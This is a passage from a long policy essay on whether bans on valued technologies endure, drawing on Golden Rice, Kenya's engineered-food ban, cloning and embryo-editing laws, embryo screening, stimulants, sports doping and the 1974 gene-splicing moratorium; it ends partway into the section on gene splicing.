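Golden Rice should be a favourable case for engineered crops, because its main benefit goes to the people who eat it. Scientists gave it genes for making beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year, and many of them die. Poor families in Asia could gain a great deal from the rice, while European and American voters have little personal stake in it.

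Supporters sometimes exaggerate the known harm from delay. Smyth and colleagues say that holding back Golden Rice in India led to the loss of 1.4 million lives between 2004 and 2014, but they cite a study by Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman, who estimated 1.4 million lost life-years. If each child's death means the loss of 60 years of life, that is at most about 23,000 deaths, which is still a terrible loss. Opponents caused only part of the delay. The first version, announced in 2000, contained little beta-carotene, and a later one yielded less than ordinary rice in field trials, so breeders had to switch to another.

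In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow Golden Rice commercially. Masipag, a Philippine network of farmers and scientists, and Greenpeace Southeast Asia petitioned the Supreme Court in October 2022. In April 2023 the court issued a writ of kalikasan, a remedy for people whose constitutional right to a healthy environment is under threat, then sent the case to the Court of Appeals for a hearing. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit. According to Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*, the order stops commercial growing until the government has dealt with all safety, health and legal issues.

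PhilRice, the government institute that developed the local variety, has asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling. The court appears not to have decided the appeal yet, so the order remains in force.

The case supports only part of Paarlberg's theory. An international campaign group helped stop the crop, but it acted alongside Philippine farmers. Philippine officials had approved the crop, and judges, who do not answer to voters, stopped it. The children who would gain are poor and cannot organise, and parents can't tell in advance which children will go blind. The government also gives children vitamin A capsules, a partial substitute for the crop. Benefits to a country's own citizens may not protect a technology if those citizens have little political influence.

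### Kenya's reversal

Kenya banned imports of engineered food in November 2012, after a French study reported tumours in rats that had eaten engineered maize. The journal retracted the study a year later, but the ban stayed in place for almost nine more years, as the inertia view predicts.

In October 2022, during Kenya's worst drought in forty years, the cabinet of the newly elected president, William Ruto, lifted the ban and also allowed farmers to plant engineered crops. This fits Iklé's prediction better than Zambia's refusal does, because voters who feared hunger had a direct stake in the decision. The change of government may have mattered just as much, since the ban had survived a severe drought in 2017.

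Opponents immediately challenged the cabinet's decision in court. Judges suspended it within weeks, but two courts dismissed the challenges in 2023 and 2024. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal again suspended imports and planting until it could rule on an appeal by the Kenyan Peasants League. By then the decision had been official policy for more than two years, but court orders had blocked it for much of that time. A small organised group could still use the courts to keep the old restriction in place after need had pushed Kenya's elected government to change its mind.

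## Human cloning and embryo editing

Most people can refuse an engineered crop without giving up much, but many want a healthy child more than almost anything else. Cloning and embryo editing might therefore show whether a ban can survive when people want a technology for their own families. Cloning would give a child nearly the same DNA as an existing person. Heritable editing would change the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo in a way the child could later pass on. Dozens of governments forbid both, and almost everyone has obeyed. That could be because the bans work or because few people have wanted to break them.

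### Bans on cloning after Dolly

In February 1997 the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, announced that it had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Its researchers had taken a cell from a ewe's udder, fused it with an egg whose nucleus they had removed, and placed the resulting embryo in another ewe. The 277 eggs they fused this way produced one lamb.

Governments acted before anyone could try cloning a person. Within two weeks of the announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning. In January 1998, members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, began signing a protocol against creating a person genetically identical to another. France later made cloning a person punishable by up to 30 years in prison. In November 2001, Britain's High Court ruled that the law on embryos did not cover cloned ones. Less than three weeks later, Parliament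 banned placing a cloned embryo in a womb.

These bans were easy to adopt because hardly anyone argued for using cloning to have children. In Gallup polls since 2001, only about one in ten Americans has called human cloning morally acceptable.

### Why no treaty or federal law followed

Scientists also hoped to clone embryos for research. They would make an embryo from a patient's cell, grow it for a few days and extract stem cells that might replace the patient's damaged tissue. Supporters forecast treatments for Parkinson's disease, diabetes and spinal injuries. Opponents objected to creating human embryos in order to destroy them.

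France and Germany proposed a UN treaty to ban the cloning of babies in 2001. No government defended the practice, but the United States, Costa Rica and many other countries insisted that the treaty also ban cloning for research, which Britain, Belgium and others refused to accept. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the matter. The General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration in March 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity, and each government can decide what that covers. Britain voted against the declaration and continued to license cloning research.

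The US Congress deadlocked over the same question. The House of Representatives voted to ban both kinds of cloning in 2001, by 265 to 162, and again in 2003, by 241 to 155. The Senate passed neither bill. Some senators preferred to ban only the cloning of babies, but opponents of embryo research would not support a law that left the research legal. The United States therefore still has no federal statute against cloning a baby, although almost nobody in Congress wanted to allow it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has said since 1998 that anyone attempting it would need its permission, and California and several other states have their own bans.

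The failure of the broader ban is some of the best evidence for the impossibility view. Nobody had received a treatment derived from a cloned embryo, but patients' groups and scientists campaigned for the research because of the treatments it was predicted to produce, and they kept enough votes to protect it. Abortion politics also mattered, since many legislators had taken sides on embryo research before Dolly. In 2006 and 2007 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells and then human skin cells into stem cells without using embryos. This gave scientists a less contested substitute, and research on cloned embryos lost much of its appeal.

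### Law or weak demand

Bans do not appear to be the main reason nobody has cloned a child, since nobody has done it even where no ban applied. The fertility doctors Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos announced in 2001 that they planned to try, and Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, claimed in December 2002 that a cloned child had been born. None of them produced a child whom outsiders could test.

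The method was also dangerous. In 2018, Chinese researchers reported the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. They needed 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies from fetal cells, and 42 to get two live births from adult cells. Both babies cloned from adult cells soon died. Cloning a living person would mean using adult cells, so a clinic would have to recruit dozens of women and expect most of them to miscarry or never become pregnant.

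Few parents have a reason to accept such odds. Infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm, so demand would come mainly from people who insist on a genetic link they cannot get otherwise and from parents who want a copy of a dead child. Some demand probably exists, since pet owners have paid about $50,000 to clone a dog. But it is too weak for the bans on human cloning to refute the claim that bans on highly valued technologies never last. The laws may matter more in future, because they prevent fertility clinics from making the method safe through practice.

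### How embryo editing works

Embryo editing is a more serious test because it could prevent disease. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes the usual plan. A clinic collects perhaps 10 to 20 eggs from a woman and injects each with a sperm and CRISPR, which cuts the faulty gene. The cell repairs the cut, ideally by copying a correct sequence that the scientists supply. After five or six days, the clinic takes a few cells from each surviving embryo, reads their DNA and chooses one embryo to place in the womb.

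If the edit worked, every cell in the child's body would carry it, including the cells that later make eggs or sperm, so a family could be permanently rid of sickle cell disease, cystic fibrosis or Tay-Sachs disease. Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded an embryo-editing company, also estimated in 2024 that the procedure could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. Gene therapies for people already born often cost millions per patient.

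CRISPR can cut in the wrong place, and the cell can repair a cut badly or lose a whole chromosome. Newer versions, such as prime editing, change DNA without cutting through both strands. In one recent study of prime editing in non-reproductive cells, fewer than one in 500 edits caused an unintended insertion or deletion.

A harder problem is that CRISPR often edits some of an embryo's cells and misses others, a condition called mosaicism. If it missed a tenth of the cells and a clinic tested five, the chance that all five would look correct is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Testing every cell would reveal any that were missed, but it would destroy the embryo.

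### How few couples have no alternative

Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already avoid it by having a clinic screen their embryos and implant a healthy one. When both parents carry one faulty copy of the cystic fibrosis gene, each embryo has a three-in-four chance of being free of the disease. If the couple produces five embryos, the chance that all five are affected is about one in a thousand.

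Embryo screening fails when every embryo would inherit the disease. This happens when each parent has two faulty copies of the gene or, if one copy is enough to cause the disease, when either parent has two. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States would fit this description. In vitro fertilisation at American clinics leads to about 96,000 births a year.

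More couples elsewhere would be certain to pass on a genetic disease. *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), a report by the National Academies and the Royal Society, estimated that up to 200 couples in India would be certain to pass on beta thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and thousands in sub-Saharan Africa might be certain to pass on sickle cell mutations. But many of those couples cannot afford fertility treatment, let alone a campaign to change the law.

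Demand for embryo editing could grow for two reasons. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist in Oregon who advises Harrington's company, thinks that if editing proves safe, doctors could extend it to older women who produce few embryos. With two embryos instead of five, the carrier couple's chance of having no healthy one rises to about 6 per cent. The second reason is the success of ordinary gene therapy. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that patients treated this way can still pass on their mutations. If more of them live to have children, more couples may find that both partners have the same disease. But parents have less need to edit an embryo if doctors can treat the child after birth.

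### What national policies forbid

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. It distinguished editing embryos in a laboratory from using edited embryos to start a pregnancy.

| Policy | Laboratory research only | Starting a pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 23 countries, 4 with exceptions | 75 countries, 5 with exceptions |
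| Explicitly permitted | 11 | 0 |
| No policy, or an unclear one | 62 | 21 |

Governments thus restrict research far less than pregnancies, much as British law does with cloned embryos. An entrepreneur could legally develop the method in many countries but would struggle to find one that clearly allows its use to start a pregnancy.

The count overstates how many countries have passed a law, because it includes guidelines and professional codes as well as legislation. In *Response to Levrier re*, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) explained that they classified the texts without examining each one in its national context. Darnovsky and Hasson worked for the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns against heritable editing.

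South Africa's position on heritable genome editing is unclear. According to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), lawyers disagree about whether the country's statutory ban on cloning babies also covers editing. A national ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates called for wider consultation. The council says that neither the statute nor the guidelines authorised heritable editing. A national meeting in October 2026 discussed what should replace the section but reached no decision on whether to permit editing.

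### The American budget rider

The United States forbids pregnancies with edited embryos through a clause of about 100 words in a spending bill. Robert Aderholt, a Republican congressman from Alabama, introduced the clause, and Congress first enacted it in December 2015. Normally, anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological product on people applies to the FDA and may begin the trial after 30 days unless the agency objects. The clause bars the FDA from accepting any application that involves an embryo with a heritable modification. Such a trial therefore cannot begin by default, and the agency cannot approve it even if it thinks the treatment is safe.

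Congress has kept renewing the rider, even though it expires with each year's budget and so should be easy to remove. In May 2019, six months after the world learned of the Chinese experiment, a House subcommittee left it out of a draft bill, but the full committee put it back in June. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) found it in the fiscal 2027 spending bill that passed the House on 4 June 2026.

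The need to renew the rider every year may protect it. Legislators do not vote on it separately, and few would risk delaying money for farms and drug safety to remove it. Staff can copy last year's text into this year's bill, and when Congress misses its deadline, a stopgap budget normally carries the old conditions forward. Anyone who wants to remove the rider has to start a public argument about "designer babies" for the sake of perhaps a dozen couples a year, and until recently no company had a reason to pay for that campaign. The rider also blocks trials of mitochondrial donation, a treatment for a different group of inherited diseases, and families affected by those diseases have been the rider's most sympathetic opponents.

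Ben Hurlbut, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, told Undark that the rider has "held a line" while people decide whether the halt should be permanent. Barnett expected the same inertia from an AI pause.

### He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited in his laboratory. The edit was meant to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The fathers in the experiment had HIV and the mothers did not. Clinics can already wash sperm to keep the virus from reaching the mother or child, so the couples did not need editing to have healthy babies. Chinese rules kept people with HIV out of fertility clinics, so some of the couples may have joined mainly to get in vitro fertilisation.

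China had guidelines against implanting edited embryos but no specific criminal penalty. Investigators found that the team had forged an ethics approval, and in December 2019 a court sentenced the scientist, He Jiankui, to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. A third child had been born by then. Zimmer (2026) notes that nobody has independently examined the children, whom He Jiankui described in January 2026 as healthy. Nobody has proved that they are resistant to HIV.

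As Stock had predicted, one trained person with private funding could break the rules. The authorities learned of the experiment when journalists and the scientist made it public, so they might not notice a clinic that kept its work secret. But the experiment did not start a trade in embryo editing. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, proposed in 2019 to edit embryos for deaf couples whose children would all inherit their deafness. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and Rebrikov has not announced a birth.

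Governments responded by making the bans stricter. Since March 2021, anyone who implants an edited or cloned embryo in China has faced up to seven years in prison. Japan had relied on guidelines until its parliament passed a criminal ban on 17 July 2026. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) reports that anyone who places an edited embryo in a human or animal womb faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both. The law also covers embryos made from eggs or sperm grown from stem cells. Basic research remains legal, but researchers must send the government their plans and wait 60 days before starting.

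The violation in China strengthened the ban, probably because it endangered children without giving other parents anything they wanted. Mass defiance of American Prohibition, by contrast, weakened that ban.

### Companies and the call for a moratorium

On 27 May 2025, three organisations called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing: the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, a trade group. ISCT (2025) argued that scientists had not shown the method to be safe, that few patients needed it while other therapies were advancing quickly, and that countries had not agreed on the ethics. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the statement has no legal force.

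The groups know the science well, but many of their members develop gene therapies that treat patients after birth. Embryo editing could compete with those products, and a scandal over children harmed by it could turn the public against all gene editing. Their opposition therefore puts an established industry on the side of the ban.

Some companies now have a financial interest in embryo editing being allowed. Harrington's company, Preventive, announced in October 2025 that it had raised almost 30 million dollars, according to KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*. Its backers include Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025) reported in *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* that the company was working towards the birth of a child from an edited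 embryo. Preventive says it will not begin human trials until it has established that the method is safe.

Because of the rider, Preventive has considered working abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates, which Baylis and colleagues listed among the five countries whose prohibitions allow exceptions. Patent licences could also restrict an American company. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts that licenses the newer editing methods, told Undark that its written licences forbid use in human reproduction. This condition could apply even in a country with no ban, if the patents apply there.

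Manhattan Genomics, a New York company, said on its website that it was advocating a revision of the rider, but it stopped work at the end of 2025 after a dispute between its founders, Cathy Tie and Eriona Hysolli. In March 2026 Tie launched a successor, Origin Genomics, which promises to operate only in the United States. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, a hostile account, says that Tie hopes to use state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments. This looks unlikely to work, because a state cannot exempt a company from federal drug law.

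None of these companies has announced a pregnancy, and neither the 2025 moratorium call nor the companies' lobbying has changed American law. The three organisations repeated their call in November 2025 after reports about the companies. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, August 2026) restated the case, with lack of medical need as the first argument. The newer methods have not yet removed the safety objection. A June 2026 headline on ISCT's news page reads "Base editing in human embryos fixes some mutations and creates others".

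Professional opinion may be softening. In a 2026 column republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, a columnist reported starting to hear from scientists who secretly favour a looser approach but are mostly too timid to say so publicly. Such taboos can weaken quickly, as the one on geoengineering research did.

### Whether the ban has met a strong benefit

Supporters of embryo editing cite polls to argue that the public agrees with them. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth. But majorities in 16 of those countries called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. Many people apparently approve of the treatment but object to the research needed to develop it, and a politician who defends the ban can appeal to that objection.

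The ban on heritable editing has held so far, but the promised medical benefit would help very few couples, and nobody can yet deliver it. The impossibility view concerns stronger demand than that. Some advocates of the technology agree that the medical case is weak. At a 2025 conference in Berkeley, Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, dismissed the medical benefit because screening already works for nearly everyone, and argued that editing is useful only for enhancement.

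The restrictions still have an effect, though. Without the rider, Preventive could ask the FDA for a trial once it had enough evidence, and it would have less reason to look at the Emirates. The bans also delay the proof that might undermine them. Berry estimated that a well-funded team could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months, but the gene-therapy societies think it would take much more than a decade to understand the risks. Even the birth of a healthy child in the Emirates next year would provide little evidence about diseases that appear in middle age or about the next generation.

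Courts could also overturn a ban before voters change their minds. At the South African meeting, the legal scholar Donrich Thaldar argued that the constitutional right to make reproductive decisions should extend to heritable editing, citing a recent ruling on choosing a child's sex. If judges agreed, the state would have to justify its restrictions, and a few couples could challenge a ban without having to persuade parliament.

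Countries might relax bans on embryo editing if it became safe and some families had no other option, as Germany did with its ban on embryo screening. Stock had cited the German ban as one that rich couples avoided by travelling. In 2010 a German court acquitted a doctor who had screened embryos and reported himself to the authorities, and the next year parliament legalised screening for serious inherited diseases. By then, parents in neighbouring countries had been using screening to have healthy children for about two decades.

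## Enhancing healthy people

German law lets couples screen embryos for serious inherited diseases, but not for height or intelligence. Many countries draw a similar line between therapy, which treats or prevents disease, and enhancement, which improves the capacities of a healthy person. A ban on enhancement alone may be harder to maintain than a ban on a whole technology, because clinics already have the equipment and doctors who know how to use it.

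Human growth hormone shows that regulators can expand what counts as treatment without allowing every enhancement. American doctors first prescribed it to children whose bodies made too little. In 2003 the FDA also approved it for roughly the shortest 1 per cent of children, including those with normal hormone levels. Anyone who supplies it to healthy adults to build muscle or slow ageing still risks up to five years in prison.

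In his 2002 debate with Fukuyama, Stock argued that the line between therapy and enhancement would blur further, with ageing as his main example. Suppose a drug added a healthy decade to life by strengthening the immune system and the body's ability to repair its cells. It would be an enhancement because people would live longer than they normally do, but also preventive therapy because it would delay heart disease, dementia and cancer. A government could hardly ban the enhancement and keep the therapy, since the same drug would provide both.

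This objection is strong against a general ban on enhancement but weaker against narrow bans. Lawyers may never agree on how to classify a drug that slows ageing, but they can tell a test for cystic fibrosis from a test for height.

### Choosing among embryos

A test for a single-gene disease checks for a known mutation and usually gives a clear result. But most diseases and traits depend on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Companies add up these effects to give each embryo a polygenic score, which predicts only whether the child is somewhat more or less likely than average to develop a disease or be tall.

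In 2019 Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the embryo with the highest score would add about 2.5 centimetres of height or 2.5 IQ points on average. A simple formula shows why the gain is small:

expected gain = m × s × √(R²/2)

Here s is the standard deviation of the trait, which is 15 points for IQ, and R² is the share of the variation in the trait between people that the score accounts for. The formula halves R² because embryos from the same parents differ less than unrelated people do. The last term, m, is how many standard deviations the best of a group typically stands above the group's average, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. If R² is 5 per cent, choosing the best of five embryos adds about 2.8 IQ points and choosing the best of ten adds about 3.6, so doubling the number of embryos adds less than a point.

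More accurate genetic scores would allow larger gains. The Guardian reported in 2024 that staff at Heliospect, an American company, had told prospective customers to expect a gain of more than six IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. That would require a score that explained about 14 per cent of the variation in IQ.

For diseases, the gain depends on how parents choose embryos. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, calculated that discarding only embryos with very high risk scores reduces risk little, but that implanting the lowest-scoring embryo can reduce it substantially. Suppose a disease affects one person in 100 and the score accounts for 7 per cent of the differences in underlying risk. In their model, choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos roughly halves the risk, to about one in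 200, so about 200 couples would have to do this to prevent one case. Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021), in *What's the use?*, a commentary on the study, concluded that such screening has few benefits. The review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* adds that published estimates describe a best case, since many patients have fewer than five embryos and the chosen one may not implant.

British law allows clinics to test embryos only for conditions that the fertility regulator has approved, and does not let them choose embryos by polygenic score. But in December 2025 the Guardian reported that some patients were asking British clinics for their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to Herasight, an American company, for ranking. This let them have their embryos ranked without travelling or having the clinic perform a forbidden test.

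The United States has no federal law on which traits parents may select. Genomic Prediction, which began selling polygenic scores in 2019, claims that 173 clinics in 37 countries use its technology (BioEdge, 2025), though many may use only its simpler tests. Professional organisations have called the promises of companies selling these scores premature and reckless, according to *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026). *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* (Waters, Graham and colleagues, 2025), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, urged Congress to impose strong oversight. Neither effort has led to a federal ban. Customers and investors would now lose something if there were one, even though the benefits they have paid for are still mostly forecasts.

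### Whether Germany's neighbours undid its ban

Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 did not mention genetic screening, which was then barely possible, but most lawyers thought the act prohibited it. In July 2010 the Federal Court of Justice cleared a doctor who had screened embryos to test the law, ruling that the act did not clearly forbid screening.

Parliament then had to decide. In July 2011 it voted 326 to 260 to keep a general ban but allow screening when the parents' genes create a high risk of serious disease, or when stillbirth or miscarriage is likely. An ethics committee must approve each case. The detailed rules took effect only in 2014.

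The Belgian and British clinics that treated richer German couples probably helped bring about this change by showing that the method worked. But they had been open for most of the twenty years of Germany's ban, and the option of travelling may even have prolonged it. Supporters of the new law also had a strong argument based on German abortion law. A woman could legally end a pregnancy after a prenatal test found a serious disease, so it seemed cruel to forbid a test that would have spared her the abortion. Switzerland, which also had permissive neighbours, relaxed its ban after about 62 per cent of voters approved the change in referendums in 2015 and 2016.

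Both countries still forbid parents to select for intelligence or height, so having permissive neighbours did not end the ban on enhancement, even after the ban on therapy ended. But few couples have had much reason to travel for enhancement, because the expected gain is two or three IQ points.

### What people approve of and what they choose

Polls show far more support for treatment than for enhancement. In 2018 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether changing a baby's genetic characteristics was an appropriate use of medical technology or took it too far. The share who called it appropriate was 72 per cent for treating a serious disease the baby would have at birth, 60 per cent for reducing the risk of a serious disease later in life, and 19 per cent for making the baby more intelligent. In Pew's 2020 survey of 20 countries, median support for making a baby more intelligent was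 14 per cent, though support in India was 64 per cent.

People give similar answers about embryo screening, which does not change any genes. A survey led by researchers at Harvard Medical School found that three in four American adults supported estimating an embryo's risk of conditions such as diabetes, heart disease and depression. About a third approved of predicting traits unrelated to disease.

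A 2026 experiment suggests that this difference shrinks when people have to choose between embryos. Edmond Awad and colleagues asked 735 Americans which tests they would want. They gave another 732 the genetic predictions for pairs of embryos and asked them to pick one from each pair. The University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* reports the results.

| Attribute | Would test for it | Fall in the chance of choosing an embryo with a raised risk |
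|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 percentage points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

People avoided a raised risk of low IQ more than a raised risk of poor eyesight, although only poor eyesight is a medical condition. A parallel study of 623 adults in China had similar results. But the choices were hypothetical, and the predictions looked equally reliable for every attribute, which made the weak predictions about behaviour seem better than they were. Support for testing was higher than in earlier surveys, perhaps because Awad and colleagues asked about avoiding low IQ, while earlier researchers had asked about selecting for high IQ.

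If the result holds in real clinics, a law that prevents parents from getting the information will be easier to keep in place than one that gives them the information but forbids them to use it. The patients who sent data from British clinics to Herasight already had the information.

### Stimulants

Fukuyama's example of a workable line between treatment and enhancement was Ritalin, a stimulant that doctors may prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) but not to help a healthy student concentrate. In the US government's 2023 household survey, about 1.4 per cent of people aged 12 and over, or nearly 4 million, had misused a prescription stimulant in the past year. Some of them wanted to get high or lose weight. Misuse is much more common among students. In a 2015 review of earlier studies, Benson and colleagues estimated that 17 per cent of American college students had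 misused these drugs.

Students who take ADHD pills without a prescription usually get them from friends who have one, so much of the illegal supply comes through the exception for treatment. Doctors also have no blood test or scan for ADHD, so they rely on the symptoms patients describe, and a healthy person can learn what to say. A regulator would therefore find it harder to check whether a patient has ADHD than whether an embryo carries a particular mutation.

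Even so, the ban has lasted for decades with little organised opposition. People who want the drugs badly can usually get them, so they don't need to campaign to change the law. The benefit for healthy people is also doubtful. In a 2023 experiment, Bowman and colleagues gave 40 volunteers stimulants or a placebo before a set of difficult puzzles. The volunteers worked harder but less effectively when they took the drugs.

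### Why sport keeps its doping bans

Athletes have stronger reasons to take drugs than students do, and many take them, but sport has kept its bans for more than half a century. One reason is that a drug benefits an athlete mainly when rivals do not have it. In the men's 100 metres final at the 2024 Olympics, the last finisher was 0.12 seconds, or just over 1 per cent, behind the winner. A drug that made one finalist 1 per cent faster could win him a medal. If all eight took it, they would finish in much the same order and all run the health risks. Even athletes who are tempted to dope may therefore prefer a rule that stops everyone.

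Sport also has something close to a single rule-maker, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA). Olympic sports apply its code worldwide, so a banned sprinter cannot simply compete in another country. Officials can demand urine or blood samples at almost any time, and a first deliberate offence normally brings a four-year ban, which can end a career.

Testing catches only a small share of offenders. The review *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* reports positive results in 0.5 per cent of tests at the 2011 World Athletics Championships and 3.6 per cent at that year's Pan-Arab Games. Researchers surveyed athletes at both events, using a method in which chance determined whether each athlete answered a question about doping or a harmless one. They estimated that 43.6 per cent of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1 per cent at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the previous year.

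*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) reports much lower estimates from a second survey at the same events. Each athlete read five statements, four about birthdays and one admitting to doping, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement had a one-in-two chance of being true, so athletes who had not doped would report two on average. An average of 2.2 across all athletes would mean that about 20 per cent had doped. The estimates were 21.2 per cent for the World Championships and 10.6 per cent for the Pan-Arab Games, though the first could plausibly be from 10 to 33 per cent. Petróczi and colleagues, who belong to a WADA working group, note that most comparable studies fall between 0 and 25 per cent. They also found signs that almost a third of the athletes at the World Championships had not followed the instructions, so their own figure is uncertain too.

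For *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, Davoren, Rulison and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,398 US athletes anonymously. Between 6.5 and 9.2 per cent admitted using something prohibited in the past year. The most common violation was using cannabis in competition, and only 2.9 per cent reported using substances or methods that athletes use mainly to dope. In 2021 the US Anti-Doping Agency punished 32 of the 3,229 athletes it tested, or about 1 per cent.

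On any of these estimates, far more athletes dope than officials catch. The ban survives partly because offenders hide what they do. An athlete who won with drugs does not want to campaign to legalise them, because rivals would then take them openly and everyone would value the medal less.

### The Enhanced Games

On 24 May 2026, a company held the Enhanced Games in Las Vegas, where athletes could use drugs that ordinary competitions ban. The Games paid $250,000 for a win and a $1 million bonus for beating a world record. Their founder, Aron D'Souza, presented enhancement as a matter of individual freedom and promised that athletes would break records, according to Bangor University's *The Enhanced Games set out to transform sport* (2026).

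The organisers said that 38 of the 42 competitors had taken testosterone, other steroids and similar drugs under medical supervision for eight weeks. Only one competitor beat a world record time. *Enhanced Games* (Muller, 2026) reports that the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev swam 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds inside the record, in a type of swimsuit that the Olympics have long banned. The drugs may therefore not fully explain his time. *Clean Athletes Stole the Show at the Enhanced Games* (Front Office Sports, 2026) reports that three winners said they had taken no drugs. One was Fred Kerley, a former world champion, whose time of 9.97 seconds in the 100 metres would have come last in the Olympic final. The results are a poor measure of what drugs can do, because the fields were small and the athletes' abilities varied widely.

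Enhanced Group estimated the live audience for the first Enhanced Games at about 250,000. The company lost $61.9 million that quarter, despite $32 million in sponsorship for the event. Its shares had fallen almost 84 per cent since January when Front Office Sports published *Enhanced Games Parent Company Posts $62M Loss After Debut Event* (2026). Edgeman's *Enhanced Group Bets on Live Entertainment With Deal for 77% Stake* (2026) reports that the company plans to halve the length of the 2027 Games to three hours, with fewer athletes and smaller prizes.

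Athletes may be keener on the Enhanced Games than viewers are. Hunter Armstrong, one of the three winners who said they were drug-free, said that eight members of the American national swimming team had asked how to enter the next Games (Stewart, 2026, *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*). The money may attract them more than the drugs. But they would risk their ordinary careers, because in 2025 World Aquatics, swimming's governing body, gave itself the power to exclude anyone who takes part in such events. So far the legal alternative has not weakened the doping ban, though one unprofitable event is a weak test.

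### Gains that do not depend on beating others

Stock accepted doping bans, which enforce rules that competitors have agreed to, but denied that any government had a right to set "the rules of life". A drug that slows ageing also differs from doping in that people benefit even if everyone takes it, so users have no reason to want a ban that binds them all. Sports federations can enforce their bans by excluding athletes from competition, but a similar threat would not deter a pensioner from taking a banned drug.

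Other enhancements lie between these extremes. Extra height may help a child mainly by making other children relatively shorter. Intelligence helps people compete for university places, but it also helps them cure diseases, which benefits everyone. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) argues that companies such as Herasight press parents to help their children compete from the start of life. If so, some parents might welcome a ban for the same reason athletes do.

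That reasoning works only if one authority covers all the competitors, as in a single country or sport. Between countries with no common rule-maker, the wish to beat others can destroy a ban rather than strengthen it. Fukuyama warned that if the United States and Germany declined to enhance their children and China went ahead, the Americans would feel pressure to follow.

Longer life is probably the enhancement that people want most. When Stock pressed him about ageing, Fukuyama replied that the social costs of longer life were no reason to ban or regulate the treatments.

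## Moratoria that were lifted

Fukuyama's answer about ageing drugs fits the proof view, in which a halt ends after people see that the technology works. Three well-known halts ended before people had seen the technology work. Molecular biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974. President George W. Bush limited federal money for embryonic stem-cell research in 2001. British law long prevented clinics from offering mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment that uses part of a second woman's egg.

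| Technology | Halt began | Safety evidence | Halt ended | First delivered benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | July 1974 | Mostly from 1977 | February 1975, with strict rules that eased from 1979 to 1982 | Engineered insulin, October 1982 |
| Embryonic stem cells (US federal money) | August 2001 | Trials in patients from 2010 | March 2009 | Small trials after 2010 |
| Mitochondrial donation (Britain) | 1990 | Expert reviews in 2011, 2013 and 2014 | February 2015 | Births by 2023 |

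Only the first was strictly a moratorium. The second was a funding bar, and the third was a ban, though in 2008 Parliament gave ministers a way to lift it without a new act.

### The 1974 halt

Gene splicing relies on restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs. One of them, EcoRI, leaves short loose strands at each cut that stick to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. A scientist can therefore join a toad gene to a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA. Biologists call the combined molecule recombinant DNA. If the scientist puts it into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, the bacterium copies the toad gene whenever it divides.

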